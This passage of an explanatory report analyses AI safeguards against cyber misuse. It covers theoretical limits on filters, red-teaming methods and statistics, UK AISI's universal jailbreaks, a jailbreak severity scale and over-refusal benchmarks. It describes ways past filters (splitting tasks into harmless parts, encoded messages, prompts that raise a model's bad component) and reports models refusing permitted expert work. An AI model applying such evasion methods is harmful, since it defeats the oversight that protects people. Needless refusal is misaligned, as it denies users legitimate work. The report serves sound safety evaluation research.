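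The line permits some harmful requests and blocks some legitimate ones. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program such as Linux, so having it is very weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built against widely used software. One let an attacker run code on a Linux machine without its user doing anything. The attacks did not involve getting past the classifiers on a public model, but they show how much an attacker could gain from flaws in code that everyone can read. The line would also permit requests from someone who had stolen a company's private source code.

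Some defenders have a program's binary but not its source code. Malware analysts rarely have the source because criminals seldom publish it. Anthropic lists malware analysis as benign, so its classifiers have to distinguish taking apart a virus from searching a commercial product for flaws, although the two can involve the same techniques. A hospital may depend on old software whose maker has closed, and the source code may no longer be available. Anthropic looks for flaws in closed-source software when it has permission, under the principles in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. An outside tester with the same permission may have no source code.

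The safety of letting a model find flaws also depends on how hard it is to turn those flaws into exploits. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch that fixes it, and blocks the automatic writing of exploits for this reason. If other models become good at writing exploits, the flaws that Opus 5 finds will become more useful to attackers, even with no change to Opus 5.

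Other models' progress can also make a restriction pointless. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but today it would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Opus 5 had a similar effect on Fable 5's restrictions because it was widely available and, at least in the open-source test, nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

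By October 2026, Anthropic was describing its general rule more strictly. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models, including Opus 5.5, "block most cyber work". Anthropic's guide to the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals looser safeguards, says everyone else can still review code and fix known issues. The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them has changed less. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

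A developer can also restrict what users receive instead of what they may ask. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use a separate product in which Mythos 5 scans their code. They get a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, and it prevents customers from simply asking for an exploit. But a fix reveals where the flaw was, which is dangerous if the code belongs to someone else, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

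### Harmless parts of a harmful task

People can split a harmful task into parts that are each harmless. If the policy considers each request separately, a filter that checks only one conversation may apply it correctly to every part and still not stop the task, so making the filter more accurate would not help.

When someone splits a harmful task into harmless questions, reviewing the account's whole history helps, but the developer still cannot see what that person asked another company's model or found in a textbook. Blocking all of these questions would mostly block people who have no connection to the harmful task.

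Developers can prevent more misuse by focusing restrictions on steps that are hard to complete without help and have few innocent uses. If an attacker needs such a step, blocking it may be enough to stop the task. This is one reason to restrict exploit writing more tightly than code review. This approach works less well in biology, where the difficult steps in making a weapon may also be difficult steps in making a medicine.

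### What the impossibility results prove

Ambiguous requests limit what a filter can do, even with unlimited computing power. Three theoretical results describe other limits, which arise when attackers exploit weaknesses in a filter or in a model's training.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) studies filters that judge text by its meaning. It applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Language models can write programs, so no filter can always decide whether a model's output is malicious.

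This result assumes that there is no limit on the programs and that the filter must always reach a correct answer. It does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people request, or one that blocks whatever it cannot verify. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit and are still useful.

Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on unlimited programs. If a user and a model can communicate in a code the filter cannot read, the filter cannot judge what they mean. The argument assumes that the model can use the code reliably. A filter could still block all text it cannot read, but it would also block some legitimate text.

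Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined the model's trained behaviour instead. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training reduces the weight of the bad component, α, but a prompt that resembles the bad component's typical output raises it again. In a simplified version, suppose each sentence of the prompt is k times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After n sentences:

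odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × kⁿ

If α is one in a million and k is 4, the attacker needs about 10 sentences to make the two components equally likely. If further training cuts α to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 15, so a thousandfold reduction in α adds only about five sentences.

The theorem applies when training has made a behaviour rare without removing it, so that α is above zero. It also assumes that the two components are distinguishable and that the model shifts between them as the formula describes. Real models may not separate cleanly into two components. The result shows that a suitable prompt exists but not how hard it is to find, and it does not cover a separate classifier that might block the prompt.

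*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) examines filters that are separate from the model they protect. Developers usually want such a filter to use much less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, an attacker can exploit this difference by easily constructing harmful prompts that the model can interpret but that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

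The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain puzzles take a minimum amount of computation to solve. They show that vulnerable models exist, not that every model is vulnerable or that attackers commonly use such prompts. They also concern filters outside the model, which have no access to its internal workings. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement cannot be separated from its intelligence.

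The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use have that access, so they fall outside this setting. So does a filter with as much computing power as the model, though running one could double the cost of each answer. Neither design is certain to work, and DeepMind's probe still missed many of the attacks rewritten as stories.

### Imperfect and good enough

All three results concern whether an attack can succeed at all. They support the claim that no filter is perfect, which Anthropic largely accepts when it compares jailbreaks to the vulnerabilities found in all software. They don't show that no filter is good enough, because that depends on how often attacks succeed, what resources they require and how much harm follows, and none of the theorems measures these.

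A simple calculation shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose an attack requires five steps that the developer tries to block. Each time the filter stops an attempt, there is a 5% chance that the developer notices and closes the attacker's account for good. The attacker keeps trying until all five steps succeed or the account is closed. If r is the chance that a single attempt gets past the filter, then:

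chance of completing all five steps = [r / (r + (1 − r) × 0.05)]⁵

| Chance that one attempt gets past the filter | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.013% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 97% |

None of these filters is perfect, but the attack is about 7,000 times less likely to succeed against the first than against the third. The last row resembles a case where the attacker has a universal jailbreak. The figures are invented and assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker cannot open another account. If new accounts are easy to get, even the first filter offers much less protection.

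Whether 0.013% is low enough depends on the harm and on how many people try. It probably is low enough for the theft of customer data from a small shop, partly because the thief has other ways in. If a thousand people tried to build a biological weapon under the same conditions, the chance that at least one would complete all five steps would be about 13%.

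## How resistance to attack is tested

That calculation used invented figures for the chance that one attempt gets past a filter. To estimate the real chance, developers and outside experts attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. They use fixed lists of harmful prompts, human attackers and automated attackers that adapt. Some governments also run their own tests. Different tests can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company cut the success rate of its best automated attack to zero, but government testers still found other ways past the safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours.

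### What testers measure

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If a tester sends 100 prompts for each of 10 harmful goals, and only one prompt works for each of 5 goals, the success rate is 0.5% per prompt but 50% per goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals with this by giving results for a stated number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

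The number of hours testers need to first succeed indicates how much skilled labour an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) reported that the first success took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time also depends on the testers, since a team that has already attacked one version of a system has a head start on the next.

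Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts so that they can compare classifiers that have been tested different amounts. But adding careless attempts lowers the rate without making the classifier any safer. The counts are also often small, as when they compare 13 jailbreaks with 2.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its above-guessing performance under the first attack and about 49% under the second. An attacker who needed many correct answers in a row would get little from the model under the first attack.

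Defenders cannot count on a jailbreak making a model less capable. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6, with blocking switched off, on a set of tasks about software flaws. The model solved 83.0% of them with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

### Fixed sets of prompts

A fixed set of test questions takes few resources to run and lets a developer compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic ran both tests without its classifiers, so the scores measure the model and any system prompt rather than the whole system.

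The scores also depend on how strict the graders are. Many of the failures in tests without a system prompt involved illegal drugs. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as failures because they gave practical detail, even when the model had discouraged drug use.

A fixed test set cannot show further improvement once a system gets full marks. Fable 5.1's classifiers already get full marks on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber examples. Developers can make a harder set from attacks that worked before. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

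Comparing models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts can favour the newer model. For its fixed tests of Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Good results on that half are better evidence that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

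A fixed set of test requests is more informative when it also includes harmless ones, because it can then show whether a model refuses too much. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

Developers also use fixed tests to check repairs. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) states that the stricter classifier Anthropic trained after the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence about that technique but little evidence about whether the classifier would block a new one.

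### Human testers and bounties

Human testers can change their approach when an attack fails. To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required an exploit for a publicly documented software flaw. The testers did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

They did report 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. In one, Fable 5.1 had found and fixed a flaw, which the policy permits. Anthropic concluded that in the other ten, the model had answered only requests the policy allows. Four of those ten sessions still ended in a working exploit, each with help from a second, less capable model.

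Whether Fable 5.1 passed therefore depends on what the test is for. Its classifiers applied the policy correctly, but in four sessions an attacker would have got what they wanted. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Results for the second model working alone would have settled this, but Anthropic gives none.

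Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. A result of zero does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If p is the chance that one try succeeds and the tries are independent, the chance of 6,700 failures in a row is (1 − p)^6,700. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the solution of:

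(1 − p)^6,700 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 6,700 ≈ 0.045%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n failures and no successes, the success rate is probably below 3/n.

The bound holds only for tries of the same kind. If nobody at 10a Labs thought of a particular approach, the 6,700 failures are no evidence of whether it would work. The tries are also unlikely to be independent, because testers usually send many variations of one idea. Suppose the 6,700 prompts were variations on 50 ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The test would then amount to 50 tries, and the bound would rise from 0.045% to about 6%.

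By the same reasoning, if testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 74 hours without one suggest that they need at least 25 hours on average to find one. This estimate applies to testers with the skills and access of Trajectory Labs, and a stronger team might need far less time.

Bounties can bring in a wider range of people, because the developer pays for results rather than choosing who does the work. Anthropic has opened a programme to collect reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far this kind of reporting can be adapted to AI safeguards.

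A successful submission to a bounty program proves that a weakness exists. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the safeguards are strong, that few people tried, or that someone with a working jailbreak preferred to keep or sell it. A developer that wants to use an unclaimed bounty as evidence should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what they could have earned.

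### Automated attackers that adapt

An automated attacker is usually a language model that tries an attack, sees the result and tries again. The one Anthropic uses for cyber tests has no safety training and simulates a human red-teamer. It can call the protected model up to 400 times. It is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

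Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as locking the files on a test machine as ransomware would, so success does not depend on a grader's interpretation. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. This is good evidence that the update did not weaken the safeguards against this attacker. An attacker with 4,000 calls, or one built on a stronger model, might do better against both versions.

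Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested Fable 5.1 with an attacker trained on a range of strategies, including some that people had used in its public competitions. The attacker tried to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and succeeded with two of the dual-use ones. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in code, which the policy permits, but not to write a working exploit.

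OpenAI has put far more computation into automated attacks. To look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single chip. With blocking on, the best attack it found got the model to solve 10% of the software tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none under the same attack.

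OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for Astra, but this figure covers only part of the testing and excludes the computation the attackers used. OpenAI also says its newer attackers are more efficient. For these reasons, we cannot tell from the two totals which model faced the harder test. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

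OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. This is true if a single failure ends the attack. With a 90% chance of success at each of 50 exchanges, an attacker would complete all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry after a failure would need only about 56 attempts on average to complete all 50. Anthropic's automated attacker is allowed to retry, so its results do not depend on OpenAI's assumption that a single failure ends the attack.

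Independent researchers have also run automated attacks. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study used four families of jailbreak and made hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of three AI models rechecked every attempt that a first judge had marked as a success. If the first judge wrongly marked 0.1% of 300,000 failed attempts as successes, the panel would have 300 false jailbreaks to catch. But it would not have found successes that the first judge missed.

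Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This conflicts less with the results for cyber safeguards than it seems to, because a ten-category test probably includes many harms that Anthropic leaves mainly to the model's own training, while Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked an area with strict classifiers. But strict classifiers are also vulnerable to automated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

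### Why repeated attempts matter

Automation also makes it cheap to keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.045% | 0.4% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

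Someone who can make 1,000 attempts would therefore have about a 63% chance of getting past a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts. The second row uses the bound from the 10a Labs test. Even 6,700 failed attempts in a row are compatible with a 36% chance that a similar attacker would succeed within 1,000 tries.

Developers can reduce these chances by limiting how many tries an attacker gets. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set risk levels and may restrict or ban them. If each failed try carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try would have about a 9% chance of getting through before losing the account.

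With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success returns to about 61%. Identity checks and limits on new accounts therefore affect robustness as much as a better classifier might. Tests that give the attacker unlimited tries on one account omit this protection, making the system look weaker than it is. A test of the complete system would also measure how soon the developer notices an attacker and how easily that attacker can return.

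### Government testing

Government testers can get access that ordinary attackers lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, model versions without some guardrails, and internal policy guidance. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and switched off some protections and account enforcement so the testers could examine individual parts of the safeguards.

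This access helps testers find weaknesses before attackers do, but it makes the resulting times hard to interpret. An outsider who cannot see why a monitor blocked a request would probably need longer than UK AISI. However, UK AISI has one team, while a popular model may face thousands of attackers who can share what they learn.

In the best-known recent result, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final version because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error. The serious jailbreaks that private testers had found no longer worked on the final version, but this shows only that OpenAI had blocked attacks it already knew about.

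UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI had strengthened the system. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round that OpenAI had reported by July 2026, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This is strong evidence that fixing known jailbreaks had not removed the underlying weakness.

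Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which seems a much better result than GPT-5.5's. Luck probably doesn't explain so large a gap, but the two tests also had different criteria for a successful attack. UK AISI needed only prohibited answers from the model, while Trajectory Labs needed a complete, working exploit. The testers also had different skills and probably different access. To compare the safeguards fairly, the same team would have to attack both systems with the same goals and the same information.

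The private tests of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, were also more favourable than the government tests of GPT-5.6. Four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get prohibited help while leaving the model able to do the work. Astra may well be more robust, since OpenAI trained it specifically to resist jailbreaks. But the firms could have found jailbreaks that did not qualify because they were narrower or did more damage to the model's abilities, and the result does not show how Astra would fare against UK AISI.

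Earlier government results show that investment in safeguards can make attacks take much more effort. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period, though testers had eventually broken every system they tried. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so developers cannot expect safeguards to improve simply because their models become more capable.

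### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks treats a trivial one and a disastrous one alike. When it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to distinguish them. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

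| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

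In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell flaw today would score zero for capability gain. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would get CJS-0 even if it were public and anyone could use it. In December 2021, reviewers could have raised the jailbreak above its provisional level, because the rules allow this for a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

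The scale is an early draft, and its discoverability criterion has a weakness. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would presumably score zero, although it took only six hours to develop and another expert team might find it just as fast. A better criterion would score how hard the jailbreak is to find independently and treat secrecy as temporary protection.

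Adding the scores also gives a narrow jailbreak a lower level, even if the one thing it unlocks is extremely dangerous. Anthropic's rule about raising levels can correct this, but only if the reviewers use it, and developers would often be scoring jailbreaks of their own products.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense for estimating the harm that one jailbreak adds. But it also lowers the severity rating of a developer's jailbreaks whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. In 2026, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A serious jailbreak could therefore fall to CJS-0 within a year even if the developer fixes nothing.

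Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This covers only the top level of the scale. Outsiders would learn much more if Anthropic published the number of jailbreaks found at each level, which it could do without revealing how any of them work.

### Who tests and who pays

Developers pay for much of this testing. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, and OpenAI has long-standing relationships with the four private firms that tested its models. Testers who have worked with a developer before know its system's policies and can build on their earlier attacks, so they may find more than newcomers would. But they depend on the developer for future work, and the developer usually decides what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic, for example, reviewed the 11 possible breaks in its own product, though its review may have been fair.

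UK AISI depends on developers for access, though not for income. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably withdraw. Franco needed no special access, so the developer had less influence over the result, but it was also harder to see which layer of the system failed.

Outsiders can also examine what developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was, and compared it with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a review can reveal missing information, but confirming a robustness result requires a new test.

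A developer could reduce these conflicts by letting an outside body choose the testers, define success before testing starts, and settle disputes about possible breaks. The developer could still pay for the testing. The published results should give each team's hours, attempts, access and successes, including those of teams that broke the system.

### What would count as robust enough

OpenAI wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. Both are reasonable aims, but they are too vague for a system to clearly fail them.

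A usable standard would specify the harm, the attacker and the largest acceptable chance of success. Suppose a developer wants to limit an attacker who gets 1,000 tries to a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. Each try can then have at most about a 0.001% chance of success. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 independent tries without a success, roughly 45 times as many as 10a Labs made.

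If each failed try carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the same standard permits a success rate of about 0.01% per try. About 30,000 test tries without a success would be enough to show this. But the developer would also have to show that the 1% figure is right and that banned attackers cannot open new accounts.

Repeated tries can't cover an approach that nobody has thought of, so a standard also needs skilled people who are free to invent new attacks. It might require that three independent expert teams, each with 200 hours and a customer's level of access, fail to find a universal jailbreak that preserves most of the model's ability. A further test with privileged access could look for weaknesses that determined attackers might find later. The hours should rise with the possible harm, so that a model able to help with biological weapons gets a much longer test than one that can only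 write convincing spam.

UK AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards and an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In a safety case, test results are evidence for a claim about harm. The developer must also explain why the testers resemble real attackers, how quickly it repairs new jailbreaks and what would make it withdraw the model. It would have to repeat the tests after release, because attackers improve and each change to a classifier can introduce a new weakness.

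## How over-restriction is measured

A system that refused everything would pass every test in the last section, so developers also test safeguards on requests they should allow. Most of these tests use a fixed set of harmless prompts and measure the share the system refuses. They are simpler than red-teaming because they involve no adversary, but the results depend on who chose the prompts, who judged the replies and how closely the prompts resemble real use.

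### From alarming words to usable instructions

The early benchmarks tested whether models react to alarming words in harmless prompts, as one did to the question about killing a Python process. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 harmful ones for contrast. In their original tests, Llama 2 with its standard system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

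Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in 2024 using an automated process. Language models rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful, leaving about 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Because these prompts were selected for being refused, refusal rates on them are useful for comparing models but are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users are refused.

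Leading models now refuse so few of XSTest's harmless prompts that the test barely distinguishes between them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, a difference of only six prompts between the lowest and highest. On FalseReject, a newer set, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

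Jordan had two models sort the remaining refused prompts by what a full answer would provide. Of the prompts both models sorted the same way, 91.7% asked for something a person could use, such as instructions or code. Jordan then took 265 such requests that models refused only some of the time, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models stopped refusing 263 of them. They were evidently not reacting to the topic or its vocabulary, the kind of reaction XSTest was built to detect. It is harder to settle whether they should have answered the original requests, especially since the pool included controversial prompts as well as harmless ones.

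Good results on text may not carry over to other kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio, using queries that seem harmful but are not. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.20% of them on average, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses this method for XSTest and acknowledges that its list of phrases is incomplete. A guard model, meaning a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe, is a poor substitute because it will correctly label a needless refusal as safe and so fail to count it. When the researchers tried Meta's Llama Guard 3, it usually found less over-refusal than the phrase search did.

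Many researchers instead ask a language model to judge each reply. Under the OR-Bench instructions, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reuses, the judge labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers alternatives without answering. Both kinds of refusal count. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a full answer to a reply that refuses even safe neighbouring requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A scale keeps more information, but calculating a single refusal rate still requires a cutoff. Llama 2's original XSTest result rises from 38% to 59.6% when partial refusals are counted as well as full ones.

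Judges also disagree with each other. Jordan used two judges for each model, both from companies other than the model's developer. On a set of borderline benchmark prompts, the two agreed 85% to 94% of the time on whether the model had complied. Agreement on easier prompts is probably higher. Still, the best and worst models on XSTest are 2.4 percentage points apart, so a few disputed replies can change their order. Chance can also change it, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jordan found 399 combinations of model and prompt where this happened within four attempts.

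A judge can also learn to rely on the form of a reply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added refusal sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful replies. At least one of three such sentences changed the guard model WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.72% of the replies. Three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, did this for only 0.71%. The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful".

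WildGuard also classifies whether a reply is a refusal, and the added sentences changed that label from "answered" to "refused" for 51.52% of the replies. A researcher who used it to measure over-refusal might therefore record a refusal when a reply apologises and then helps. The experiment used harmful replies, so the size of the error on harmless ones is unknown. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies were much less affected by the added sentences when classifying harm.

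### Guard models and their labels

Guard models need their own tests because developers use them as filters around other models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for its guard, LR-GUARD, compared with 4.80% for the guard it was trained from. LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 10 safe prompts instead of 12, but it missed 9 harmful prompts instead of 6. These differences are too small to establish which guard is better.

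The 4.00% is also a poor guide to other kinds of prompt. The same version of LR-GUARD flagged 40.11% of the safe prompts in another test set, AEGIS2.0, though Islam and colleagues report this figure for only one training run. A version trained on AEGIS2.0's own labels flagged 16.46%. Much of the gap may therefore come from what each set's makers consider safe, since a guard learns the standard used to label its training data.

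In August 2026, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) compared 18 guards using harmless prompts from WildChat and harmful ones from S-Eval, a collection that includes disguised attacks. Four models answered the prompts, and three others voted on whether each prompt, chain of reasoning and final answer was safe. Human annotators decided cases where the voting models could not quote evidence for the verdict.

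Google's ShieldGemma guards and Meta's Llama Guard 2 erred heavily towards blocking. Six others, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's guard, missed considerably more than they wrongly blocked. PolyGuard-8B had one of the best balances on prompts, wrongly flagging 9.11% of safe ones and missing 9.58% of unsafe ones. If real traffic resembled the test, it would still block about one harmless prompt in 11.

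It may not, because some of TRACE's "safe" prompts look like attacks that the annotating models failed to recognise. One group of prompts hides harmful requests in a cipher or other code. ShieldGemma's small and large versions had identical scores on this group throughout, which suggests that both flagged everything. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 47.32%. If p is the share of the group labelled harmful, a guard that flags everything has:

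F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 0.4732, which gives p ≈ 0.31

Only about 31% of the encoded prompts were apparently labeled "unsafe", although S-Eval made them all from harmful requests. If a guard blocked one of the other 69%, that would count as a false positive, even though the prompt was a disguised attack.

Other disagreements about labels are matters of policy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts any refusal of a harmless task, such as translation, as over-refusal, whatever the text contains. A developer that does not want its model to translate bomb-making instructions would call that refusal correct. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) object to filters that block a harmful question when the model would have answered it safely, for example with a warning or its own refusal. By the usual definition, such a block is correct, and the user loses little by it. A developer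 that reports results on a public benchmark should therefore say which of the benchmark's labels conflict with its own policy.

### Expert questions and long tasks

Short test questions can miss restrictions that stop specialists from working. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 in the areas that its standard safety tests cover. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes much higher refusal rates when outside testers tried to measure the model's abilities. Vals AI, an evaluation company, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks that use tools, the model refused about 35% of the tasks.

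These results are compatible because a model can refuse very few requests while the classifiers around it block many. Jordan recorded refusals and blocks separately, and found that classifier blocks, which a test of the model alone would have missed, made up 73.7% of Opus 5's combined total on OR-Bench-Hard.

Fallbacks to a weaker model also complicate the count. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score, while Vals AI also published a score that counted every refusal as a failure. In Agents' Last Exam, the system could switch models mid-task and record the change only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the final answer would have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

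*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, gave the model harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic exam covering many subjects, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The range of subjects makes it possible to see whether chemists, for example, face more blocks than historians. The results come with a warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so any false-positive rate applies only to the time of testing.

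Researchers can also compare the same model under looser and stricter safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that blocked tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This comparison measures lost work rather than refusals, so it misses a block if the fallback model completes the task, even though the user may have waited longer for a worse answer.

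### Requests, sessions and users

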